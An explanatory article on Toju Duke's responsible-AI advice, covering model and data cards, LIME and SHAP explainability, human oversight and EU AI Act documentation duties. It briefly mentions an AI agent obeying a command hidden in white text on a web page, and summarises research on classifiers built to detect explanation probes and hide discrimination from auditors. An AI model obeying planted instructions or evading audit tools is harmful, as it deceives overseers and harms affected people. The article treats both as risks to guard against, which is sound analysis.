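# Toju Duke on transparency, explainability and human-in-the-loop oversight

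## Toju Duke's book and the three practices it asks of product teams

Toju Duke is a London-based author and adviser on responsible AI, the processes and checks a team uses to put AI ethics into practice as it builds and releases a system. She managed responsible AI programmes at Google, and Apress published her guide to the work, *Building Responsible AI Algorithms*, in August 2023. In it she asks product teams to document their data and models (transparency), use tools that help explain a model's outputs (explainability), and involve people in building and checking the system (human-in-the-loop oversight).

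All three practices respond to the difficulty of knowing why a machine learning model produced a particular output. A programmer can find out why a conventional program did something by reading its rules, because another programmer wrote them. A machine learning model derives its own rules from examples, and a large one stores them as billions of numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. Engineers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

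### Career and the LaMDA tests

Duke came to the field from marketing and sales. In Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke* (2023), she describes a degree in sociology and political science in Nigeria, a master's in the UK, a couple of years in marketing and then ten years at Google, first as a specialist in its advertising products and later as product lead for Google Travel in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A training course got her interested in machine learning. In the podcast episode *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy*, she recalls reading about the harm that inaccurate systems did to underrepresented groups and approaching Google's research division for a job. According to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, she began by spending a fifth of her working time with the responsible AI team. Her own accounts differ on whether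 she was a programme manager there for two years or three.

She left Google in 2023. She founded Diverse AI, a non-profit that supports underrepresented people in the field, and heads Bedrock AI, an AI products and services company. She wrote a second book, *Responsible AI in Practice* (2025), with the statistician Paolo Giudici.

Duke's advice draws on work she did at Google. LaMDA was a language model for conversation that Google described in 2022, with up to 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In The Record's *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms*, Duke says she worked with the LaMDA team to run benchmarks (standard sets of test inputs with scored outputs) before the model's release. Some of them concerned gender and professions, including whether the model called a nurse "he" or "she" and how often its outputs mentioned women, men and non-binary people.

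*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which Duke co-authored, reports tests of this kind in full for another Google language model. The researchers gave the model openings such as "She was very...", collected 800 continuations for each, and counted the descriptive words. "Pretty" was the most common word for "she" but was not in the top ten for "he". They also ran WinoGender, a benchmark that checks whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people's occupations. The model got 71.7% right, against 64.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, and did equally well on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and on sentences that go against them. A team that ran only WinoGender would have missed the bias that the word counts showed.

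The *LaMDA* paper, which Duke also co-wrote, adds a reason to test in bulk. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) warn that a model like LaMDA might rarely mention women as CEOs in conversations about management, even though no single reply breaks a safety rule. A person reading replies one at a time would find nothing to object to, because the bias shows only when many replies are counted.

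### The book and its framework

The book has 190 pages, divided into three parts and ten chapters. Duke wrote it for machine learning practitioners who want guidance, readers who want to know how algorithms cause unintended harm, and policymakers planning rules on automated systems. The contents list, the chapter abstracts and the opening lines of several chapters are free online, and Apress sells the rest.

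In August 2023 Duke summarised her framework for Future Medicine under ten headings, which match the chapters one for one:

| Part | Chapter | What Duke asks of a team |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 1. Responsibility | Know the risks of the system and review failures without looking for someone to blame |
| Foundation | 2. AI principles | Decide which applications the organisation will work on and which it will avoid |
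| Foundation | 3. Data | Check the data's accuracy, quality and legal standing, including copyright |
| Implementation | 4. Fairness | Choose fairness metrics and test the model against them |
| Implementation | 5. Safety | Run safety benchmarks and adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output |
| Implementation | 6. Humans in the loop | Have a diverse group of people label data for safety |
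| Implementation | 7. Explainability | Document and register datasets and models |
| Implementation | 8. Privacy | Protect the people in the data, for example with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution |
| Implementation | 9. Robustness | Harden the model against attack |
| Ethical considerations | 10. Ethics of AI and ML | Weigh the energy that large models use, and the pay and mental health of data workers |

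The book covers the three practices across several chapters rather than giving each its own. According to the contents list, data cards and model cards (structured records of a dataset or a model) appear in chapter 3, as part of handling data, and again in chapter 7, alongside open-source explainability toolkits and a discussion of accountability. The diversity of raters, the people who do the labelling, appears in chapter 3 and as a case study in chapter 6. In the abstract of the chapter *Explainability*, Duke puts the practices in order, saying that a team should secure a model's transparency and explainability "following HITL [human-in-the-loop] processes".

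Chapter 10 also bears on chapter 6. Duke told Future Medicine that companies pay labellers extremely low rates and that most labellers suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder because of the toxic content they see. "Most" is a strong claim, and she gave no figure for it. But if she is even partly right, a team that follows her advice on safety labelling takes on a duty of care towards the labellers, because their job is to read the material the team wants to keep away from everyone else.

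### What the terms mean

Duke separates ethical AI from responsible AI in European Business Magazine's *Championing Responsible AI*. She says the main aim of ethical AI is for the technology to benefit people and do them no psychological or physical harm. Responsible AI is "the implementation and the practical side" of that aim. For example, a team can put the ethical principle "our system should not discriminate" into practice by counting the adjectives that follow "she was very" in the system's output. (Duke seems to have been speaking in 2023, since she places ChatGPT's launch in the previous year.)

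Transparency and explainability are easy to confuse. The textbook chapter *Responsible AI* defines transparency as openness about how people built, trained, validated and deployed a system, including its data sources and limits. Explainability is the ability to say, in terms a person can use, why a model gave a particular answer or how it behaves in general.

Mortgage lending shows the difference between transparency and explainability. Duke told Silicon Republic about lending software that treated people from certain postcodes as unable to afford a mortgage, because its makers had built it on biased data. A transparent bank would disclose where its lending records came from, which groups of applicants it tested the model on and how often the model got each group wrong. An applicant could read all of this and still not know why the bank turned her down. She would also need an explanation,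 for instance that her postcode counted heavily against her. A bank could also give every applicant a reason but keep its training data secret.

Duke sometimes conflates transparency and explainability. Under "Explainability", she told Future Medicine that it is "impossible to decipher" how AI models reach their decisions, and she offered documentation as one way to help. Documentation can make a model more transparent by describing what it learned from and where it fails, but it doesn't show how the model reaches a decision. "Difficult" would also fit her advice better than "impossible", because she recommends explainability tools, which would have no purpose if the decisions were impossible to decipher.

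"Human-in-the-loop" covers two jobs. One is annotation, in which people label data or model outputs for training and testing. The other is decision review, in which a person checks the output of a system already in use and can change or stop it. With email, people do annotation when they mark thousands of old messages as spam or not spam to train a filter, and an office worker does decision review when they check the spam folder and move a misfiled invoice back to the inbox.

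Duke's 2023 summary is mostly about annotation. Duke calls for diverse safety annotators and suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In one example of annotation in practice, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers hold 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totalling 48,000 turns. Some conversations were ordinary, some were on sensitive topics and some were meant to provoke the model. Other crowdworkers checked each response against a list of safety objectives. A response counted as safe if, on every objective, at least two of three raters saw no violation. The researchers trained the model to predict these ratings and to discard draft replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold.

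In that arrangement nobody reads a reply before the user does. The raters' judgement reaches the user only through the filter, along with any blind spots they had. The paper lists some of these: people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers, the researchers wrote the safety objectives for a US context, and they did not study where raters disagreed.

Lawyers tend to mean the other job. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write about people who work with algorithms to make decisions that affect human lives, from lethal drones to cancer diagnosis. Duke moves towards this sense when she recommends that healthcare professionals take part in the loop. A company that says it has "a human in the loop" could therefore mean a rater who labelled text in the past or a doctor who can overrule the machine.

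### Why Duke thinks teams need these practices

Duke argues mainly from examples of failure. She returns to the case of the New York lawyers who were fined for filing a legal brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Another example she returns to is Amazon's recruitment tool, which the company abandoned. It favoured men's CVs over women's because it had learned from data that came mostly from men. She discussed the lawyers in a lecture described in the University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly*. The lecture also covered Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

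The Amazon example supports Duke's case for documentation well, because a record of the dataset that broke it down by gender would have shown the imbalance before anyone trained a model on it. The legal brief supports her case for human oversight less well, because a lawyer was already in the loop and could have looked up the cases in the chatbot's output. Duke says he did not know that language models make things up. If so, the brief needed a reviewer who knew the tool's limits and checked its output.

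Duke also cites Tiny Images, a collection of labelled pictures built by researchers at MIT and New York University, as a case where people caused the problem. It was later withdrawn over racist, sexist and otherwise offensive labels. Duke argued in Silicon Republic that the people who label data have biases, which end up in the technology. This is presumably why she asks for a diverse group of annotators, not just more of them.

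More broadly, Duke told Verdict, a business technology site, that companies that use AI or want to adopt it lag behind researchers in understanding how to use it responsibly. She suggested that they take "baby steps", such as listing their datasets in a public directory and testing models against benchmarks that match the intended use. Her claim about this lag is plausible because she worked between Google's research and product teams, but it rests on her own account, and she cited no survey of companies.

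Duke attributes this to money. Diverse data is expensive to collect, and the people it would help are usually a minority of customers. In AI Made Simple, she recalls that Google turned down a project to gather more representative images because it would have cost over $1 million.

When The Record asked Duke whether anything had changed since a 2019 US government study found that facial recognition worked less well on minorities, she said that any change was "not more than 5%, and it's not measurable", meaning hardly any. By the time of the podcast, the host was presenting this as a finding that bias in AI had improved by less than 5%. No measurement supports that number, and at least one points the other way. Du and colleagues reported that GLaM had closed the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences on WinoGender, and believed it was the first model to do so.

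Duke has said less about successes. When Future Medicine asked her for the best uses of responsible AI in healthcare, she said she was not aware of any, since the field was still new, and gave recommendations instead. So in 2023, at least for medicine, she could describe the harm that careless development does and the measures that ought to prevent it, but she gave no example of those measures working.

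### Her later advice

Duke has since made the argument in commercial terms. In *Using responsible AI to drive innovation in your business*, an undated article for the software company Sage, she tells businesses that responsible AI can save them from fines, reputational damage and even bankruptcy. She advises them to start from a business need and run a pilot before wide adoption, and she sets out eight principles. Two of these restate practices from her book in more specific terms. Human-in-the-loop processes should now provide "proper human supervision" in deployment as well as development, including decision review. Companies should also test their systems with explainability tools, in addition to writing model and data cards, so that documentation no longer has to serve as the explanation.

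The article's success stories are weaker support for her case. Allstate, an insurer, used a predictive model to spot customers' problems early, Toyota used cloud data to respond to drivers' emergencies within seconds, and Mastercard scans transactions for fraud. All three are reasons to adopt AI, but Duke does not say whether any of the companies kept model cards, ran explainability tests or had people review the outputs.

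Her second book turns the framework into a risk assessment method, with statistical measures for each principle and a scoring scheme. In AI Made Simple, she describes her first book as a broad, non-technical overview and recommends the second for hands-on work.

In the same interview, Duke extends her advice to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching websites and sending emails, with little or no supervision. She wants companies to log everything an agent does, including the sites it visits and the decisions it makes. Unlike a model card, which describes a system before anyone uses it, a log records what the system did. It can show afterwards that an agent obeyed a command an attacker had hidden in white text on a web page, one of the dangers Duke mentions, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email. She therefore also says that companies should never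 give agents full autonomy.

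## Documentation: data cards, datasheets and model cards

Duke told Future Medicine that documenting and registering datasets and models is "one way to help address" the black-box problem. Documenting a model means recording what it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it works. Registering it means adding it to a list that other people in the organisation can search. If a company had trained several models on Tiny Images before the dataset's makers withdrew it, a register would let the company look up which models had used it. Otherwise, it would have to ask the people who built them, some of whom might have left.

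Besides data cards and model cards, Duke's book covers datasheets, which also describe datasets.

### What each document contains

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, the first of the three formats, in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its properties. According to *Transparency In Practice* (2024), a set of lecture slides, a datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, distribution and maintenance, and any legal or ethical concerns.

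In Duke's mortgage example, the bank's staff would have to state in a datasheet whether their records covered every applicant or only those who got a loan. If the records covered only borrowers, nobody could tell from them whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Gebru and colleagues ask creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data and to answer them as they go, while the team can still fix a gap like this one and before people forget details.

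The slides describe datasheets as "hard to operationalize", meaning teams struggle to make them part of routine work. Researchers at Google treated this as a product design problem. In an early position paper on *Data Cards*, they argue that models often depend on several datasets, so people need to be able to compare the datasets' documentation. A data card therefore summarises the facts that different people need at each stage of a dataset's life. It covers where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, what uses its makers intended and which of their decisions could affect a model's performance.

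It also gives the reasons for those decisions, which are useful because the next team may have different needs. If the makers of a comment dataset deleted every comment under five words to save on labelling, a team building a filter for a chat app, where most messages are short, would know to use a different dataset.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) draws lessons from deploying more than 20 cards and uses two case studies to describe what helps organisations adopt them. This is good evidence that teams can fit data cards into their work, but the designers' experience of adoption cannot establish whether the cards lead to better models.

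Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model. It describes the model, its intended uses, its training and test data, and any ethical concerns or warnings. It also gives separate test results for different groups of people, such as women or older people, and for combinations of these groups, such as older women.

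The tests that Du and colleagues ran on GLaM belong in a model card. The WinoGender results include an overall score and a breakdown by whether a sentence fits an occupational stereotype. The word counts would go under warnings, since a company that planned to write job references with GLaM would want to know that "pretty" was the adjective it used most often for women.

| | Datasheet | Data card | Model card |
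|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A dataset | A dataset | A trained model |
| Who writes it | The dataset's creators | The dataset's creators, with its various readers in mind | The model's developers |
| When | From before collection until release | Throughout the dataset's life | When they release the model |
| Who reads it | Teams deciding whether to use the data | Anyone who works with the data or has to approve its use | People who choose, use or check the model |

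Templates for these documents run from a single page to more than ten, according to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide from a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and campaign groups. The guide also says that an internal version can be longer than a public one. For example, a company might keep a full datasheet for its engineers and publish a one-page summary. Partnership on AI also wants the documents to be accessible to civil society organisations, which may have less influence over a system than its developers or buyers and may know less about it, so an engineer's internal notes are unlikely to serve them.

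### What a model card adds to an average

An invented example shows why the breakdown by group matters. A company builds a classifier that flags toxic comments and tests it on 11,000 comments, 1,000 of which mention a particular religious group.

| Comments | Number tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Do not mention the group | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
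| All | 11,000 | 550 | 5% |

A buyer who saw only the bottom row would expect one mistake in every 20 comments. The classifier makes three in every 20 on comments that mention the group, almost four times its rate on the rest. The average stays close to the lower rate because only one comment in eleven mentions the group.

The average can even improve when the test gets worse. If the company had included only 100 comments that mention the group, the classifier would have made about 15 errors on them and 415 overall, an error rate of 4.1%. The same model would score better only because the test contained fewer of the comments it is more likely to get wrong.

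For the same reason, a model card should give the number of comments in each row as well as the error rate. With 15 errors in 100 comments, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%. With 150 errors in 1,000, the range narrows to between about 13% and 17%.

The card should also separate harmless comments that the classifier flagged from toxic ones that it missed. If most of the 150 errors are harmless comments, people who talk about their own religion will have their conversations deleted. If most are missed insults, these people will see more abuse than other users do. Making the classifier stricter would reduce the missed insults but delete more harmless comments.

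One of the two example cards in Mitchell and colleagues' paper describes the toxicity classifier behind Perspective, a Google tool for moderating comments. An early version did badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. A buyer with these figures could have waited for the later version or had a moderator check those comments.

### Whether documentation opens the black box

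Suppose the invented classifier deletes a man's comment about a festival at his place of worship. He could learn from the model card that the classifier makes many mistakes on comments like his, which would help him appeal. But like the rejected mortgage applicant, he would not learn why the decision was made. He would need a technique such as feature attribution, which scores each word by how much it contributed to the output, to find out which words led to the deletion.

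*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, lists training data, algorithms and risk management strategies among the things documentation can reveal. A description of the algorithm alone may not explain why a comment was deleted, because two classifiers with the same algorithm but different training data can classify the same comment differently.

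Duke could have made a better case for her claim. Suppose a feature attribution tool shows that the name of the religion caused the deletion. The man still doesn't know why the classifier treats the name as toxic. A data card might give the reason. For instance, it might show that raters marked 70% of the training comments mentioning the religion as toxic, because the company had collected them from a forum full of abuse. An engineer needs to know both which word caused the deletion and why the classifier reacts to it to fix the problem, so Duke has good reason to put cards and explainability tools in the same chapter.

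### Keeping the records true after release

Cards go out of date. If the company retrains its classifier in March, a model card from January gives error rates for a model no longer in use. Duke discusses accountability under four headings: governance structures, data, performance goals and metrics, and monitoring plans.

These headings match the four principles of a framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2021) lists them as governance, data, performance and monitoring. Duke uses the same order, so she probably took the headings from GAO or from someone who had. Taka Ariga (2023), then GAO's chief data scientist, testified to the US Senate that the office developed the framework after a forum in September 2020, where experts discussed how to turn principles for AI into practices that managers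 and outside assessors could use.

The headings are easiest to understand as tasks. For the toxicity classifier, governance could mean naming a person who must update the card and can withdraw the model. Under data, that person would record where the new training comments came from. Under performance, the company would set a limit, such as an error rate below 8% for every group. Under monitoring, staff would label a new sample of comments each month and compare the model's error rates with that limit.

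Partnership on AI advises organisations to decide before development starts what performance they will accept, because this helps them make trade-offs later. A team that sets its limit after seeing an error rate of 15% will be tempted to decide that 15% is fine. Partnership on AI also recommends that teams plan from the outset how to collect feedback, including from people who are affected by the system but never use it, since people often notice problems only after release.

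GAO supplies questions for each practice, addressed to the organisation, auditors and third-party assessors. Questions from outside the developer are important because a developer has little reason to look for faults in a card it wrote about its own product.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the best recent figures on disclosure. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other companies build products). The index considers all public information, not just cards, but many of its 100 indicators cover information that belongs in a datasheet or model card, such as the main sources of the data, the languages in it and the results of risk tests.

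*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

Some of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the Index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, that scored poorly. But most companies in both editions also lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral, and some stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs gave figures for its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

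The rise in 2024 calls for similar caution, because that year the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. The companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This is partly encouraging, because it means companies already had many of the missing facts and could publish them when asked.

Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens to their models after release. The companies published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or answers that were in the training data.

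Supporters of documentation can reply that an incomplete record still helps an auditor. The CLeAR Documentation Framework, a set of principles from the Shorenstein Center at Harvard, lists evaluation and auditing among the purposes of documentation. If a company writes that it tested its classifier only on English news comments, an auditor knows to try it on Spanish comments or chat messages. If the record leaves out results by group, the auditor can ask about them.

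This is convincing when the auditor can find the missing information by running the model herself. It is much weaker for training data, which only the company holds and which is one of the subjects companies disclose least about.

Partnership on AI warns that companies could also hide key information by disclosing a great deal of less important material. The 15% error rate would help few readers if it appeared on page 80 of an appendix. The guide recommends treating documentation as a process that makes a team think about its product's effects, with the document as a by-product. This is sensible advice for a team that wants to do well, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether the team followed it.

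### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to document them. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes two ways a system can count as high risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, as some medical devices do. It can also belong to an area listed in Annex III, such as employment. A recruitment tool like the one Amazon abandoned would fall under Annex III, but a toxicity classifier would probably fall under neither annex.

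The provider of such a system must produce technical documentation showing that the system complies with the Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this duty into a checklist. The provider must write the documentation before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date and include everything listed in the Act's Annex IV. One question on the checklist is whether the provider revises the documentation whenever it changes the system's architecture or adds another company's component. The Act therefore requires providers to keep their records current, whereas developers can choose whether to update a voluntary model card.

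Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. If a rejected job applicant complains after a year, there might therefore still be a full description of the system but no record of how it processed her application.

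The Act divides these duties among the companies involved. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that a company that adapts a general-purpose model usually has to document only the parts it controls, such as its fine-tuning data, and not the text on which the original developer trained the model. The original developer has separate obligations. This is reasonable, since a company can't describe data it has never seen, but it means that an employer's supplier could meet all its own duties and still know little about the underlying model's training data.

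Companies also have to work out what the law means in practice. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* cites a review of research on regulatory compliance in software. Of the 255 studies in the review that reported a difficulty, 96 said that regulations were too abstract. Technical standards should make the Act's requirements more concrete, but they are late.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the standards it had requested in 2023 were not ready. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that postponed the duties, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

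According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems under the product laws in Annex I, a year later than the Act first provided. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain the documentation duties. Until December 2027, employers will have to ask the seller of a hiring tool how often it misjudges women.

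## Explainability: methods for showing why a model gave an output

Duke opens her chapter on explainability with AI's move over the decades from logical, knowledge-based approaches to neural networks, which replaced rules that people could read with black boxes. She credits neural networks to two researchers from the University of Chicago (presumably Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who published a mathematical model of nerve cells in 1943).

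The chapter then covers explainable AI (XAI) and how to put it into practice with documents, open-source toolkits and explainability tools. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a review of the research, describes two ways to get an explanation. A team can build a model simple enough to understand, such as a short decision tree, or it can apply a "post-hoc" method to a finished black-box model. LIME and SHAP, two common post-hoc methods, can both explain a single output.

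### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply around one input. For the deleted comment about a religious festival, LIME would work like this:

1. Make several thousand copies of the comment, each with some words removed at random.
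2. Run every copy through the classifier and record its toxicity score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the scores by adding up one number per word, using only a few words.
5. Present those numbers as the explanation.

If copies that contain the religion's name score about 0.9 and copies without it score about 0.2, the name gets a large positive number. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the classifier, L is the error g makes in imitating f on the altered copies, π gives closer copies more weight and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model that people can query.

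Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a fault that was not visible in a classifier's test score. They trained the classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% right on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts with that word were about atheism. On a new set of web pages, the classifier got only 57.3% right. A second version, trained without many of these misleading words, scored lower on the held-back posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69%). Someone with only the usual test scores would have chosen the first version, but most crowdworkers who saw the explanations chose the second.

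In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, 10 of whom trusted the classifier. After LIME highlighted the parts of each image that had driven the prediction, only 3 trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that LIME can expose an obvious fault to people trained in machine learning. Faults in a lending model may be harder to recognise, since a loan officer might not know whether "14 months at current address" is a good or bad reason.

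The random copies also make LIME's explanations unstable, so two runs on the same comment may rank its words differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple model that fits if the classifier behaves erratically even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

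### Shapley values and a rejected loan

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It credits each of the model's features with a share of the difference between a given output and the average output.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants for approval. With no features known, the score is 50, the average over all applicants. For one applicant, it is 40 if the model has only her income, 45 if it has only her debt and 20 if it has both. How much each feature contributes depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

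| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 40 − 50 = −10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Debt, then income | 20 − 45 = −25 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two values add up to −30, the full drop from 50 to 20. Alone, income takes away 10 points and debt takes away 5. The other 15 points come from the combination of the two, and the averaging splits them equally.

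Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The features' scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes in a way that maintains or increases that feature's contribution. LIME's usual settings can break the first or third condition.

Exact values take a lot of computation. Two features need four scores, as in the example, but 20 features need more than a million. Software therefore estimates the values, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the general-purpose estimates assume that features are independent. But income and debt are related, because people who earn more can usually borrow more. A tool that combines one person's income with another's debt will sometimes run the model on an unrealistic case, such as a cleaner with a £900,000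 mortgage, and the output will affect the explanation.

An applicant might want an explanation so that she can challenge the decision or learn what to change to get a better result next time, according to *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Shapley values help her challenge the decision by showing that income counted most against her, so she can check whether the lender recorded it correctly.

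The values don't tell her what to change. In this small example, removing her income raises the score by 25 points, to 45, rather than by the 17.5 points she might expect. Her score with a different income is unknown until the lender runs the model with it. To advise her, the lender would have to try changes to her details in the model until it found one that led to approval, such as £4,000 less debt. The values also don't show that low income causes people to miss repayments, because they describe the model, which might be wrong about borrowers.

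Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people affected by AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation. They can ask an organisation that used a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for credit scoring, to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU postponed the rule for classifying systems as high risk but not Article 86, so the right may have little force before December 2027. Shapley values could help a lender identify the "main elements", but the article does not require the lender to explain how to get a different decision.

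### From describing explainability to scoring it

In her 2025 book with Giudici, Duke treats explainability as a technical risk to measure, along with accuracy and robustness. The statistical tools in the book's assessment framework, Safe Human-centered AI (SAFE-HAI), include Shapley values and Lorenz curves.

Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe Rank Graduation Explainability, which measures how much a model depends on a feature. It uses the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show inequality. They draw the curve by ranking people from poorest to richest and plotting the share of total income held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on.

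Suppose a model predicts pay rises of $1,000, $2,000 and $7,000 for three employees. Added up from smallest to largest, the running shares of the total form a curve of 10%, 30% and 100%. From largest to smallest, they are 70%, 90% and 100%. An analyst then removes education from the model, ranks the employees from lowest to highest by the new predictions, and adds up the original predictions in that order. If the order stays the same, education scores 0. If the bottom two swap places, the shares become 20%, 30% and 100%. Measured by area, the curve has moved 8% of the way towards the reversed one, so education scores 0.08. If the top two swap instead, it scores 0.42, because their original predictions differ by $5,000 rather than $1,000.

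A measure based on order misses some large changes. If removing education halved every predicted rise, the order would stay the same and education would still score 0. Babaei and Giudici therefore propose a measure based on how far the predictions move. (Their printed formula subtracts the result from 1, which would give an irrelevant feature the top score. Their interpretation and results make sense only without that step.)

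Babaei and Giudici tested both measures on a model of salary growth at a bank. On the new measure, education scored 0.45, gender 0.14 and age almost zero. The older measure also put education first and gender second. They take the gender score as a sign of bias in salary growth, and an auditor would want to ask about it. However, the model accounted for only about 40% of the variation in salary growth, so the scores are better evidence about the model than about how the bank sets pay.

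Scores like these help in comparing models and setting limits, which suits Duke's aim of turning principles into checks. But they only measure how much each feature matters, so a model can have precise scores for every feature and still be impossible for an employee to understand.

### Objections to explaining black boxes

LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered copies of real inputs, and a dishonest company can exploit this to hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate, for example by race, when an input looks real, but use a harmless feature when it looks like one of the altered copies. Since the explanation depends mostly on the altered copies, it makes a discriminatory model look unbiased. One of their tests used COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

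The attack requires someone who intends to deceive, so it gives an engineer little reason to distrust LIME when she debugs her own model. It is a serious problem for a regulator who accepts explanations from the company under investigation. But the attack is only useful if the classifier discriminates against real people, so a breakdown of real decisions by race, like the one in a model card, could still expose the discrimination.

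Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes, even honestly, is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should use interpretable models for decisions in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Ribeiro and colleagues support part of her argument when they write that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. If a lender explains its black box with a simple model that agrees with it 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets an explanation that doesn't match the lender's decision. The lender could avoid this by using the simple model to make its decisions, because every explanation would then be correct.

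Defenders of post-hoc tools reply that simple models often perform worse. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* says this of linear models, which can't capture complex relationships in data. Quanta Magazine (2023) reports that Rudin rejects the idea that a model has to be incomprehensible to be useful. One of her examples is a model that uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years, and it is about as accurate as the commercial COMPAS system.

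Another defence is that imperfect tools can still reveal bad decisions. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that LIME and SHAP can sometimes help researchers check whether a model's decisions are morally and socially acceptable, contrary to the claim that XAI can't. He says they do this by giving the kind of reasons a human expert would give. The "Posting" example supports him, because people could see that the classifier was using a bad reason without a perfect account of how it worked.

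The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* draws on surveys and interviews with 59 people who build AI systems and reports low confidence in existing explainability tools. It encourages builders to consider interpretable models when they need to trace a decision. This is good advice for lenders, who have a table of familiar features and owe each applicant a reason. They should use a black box only if they have tried an interpretable model and found it clearly worse. The advice is harder to follow for photos or free text, where a few readable rules rarely perform well.

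### Large language models

Feature attribution is much less informative for a chatbot than for a lending model. A prompt can contain thousands of words, and the output may be an essay instead of one score. An engineer can still measure how much each word of the prompt affected the next word of the answer, but a list of these effects would not explain why the essay reached its conclusion.

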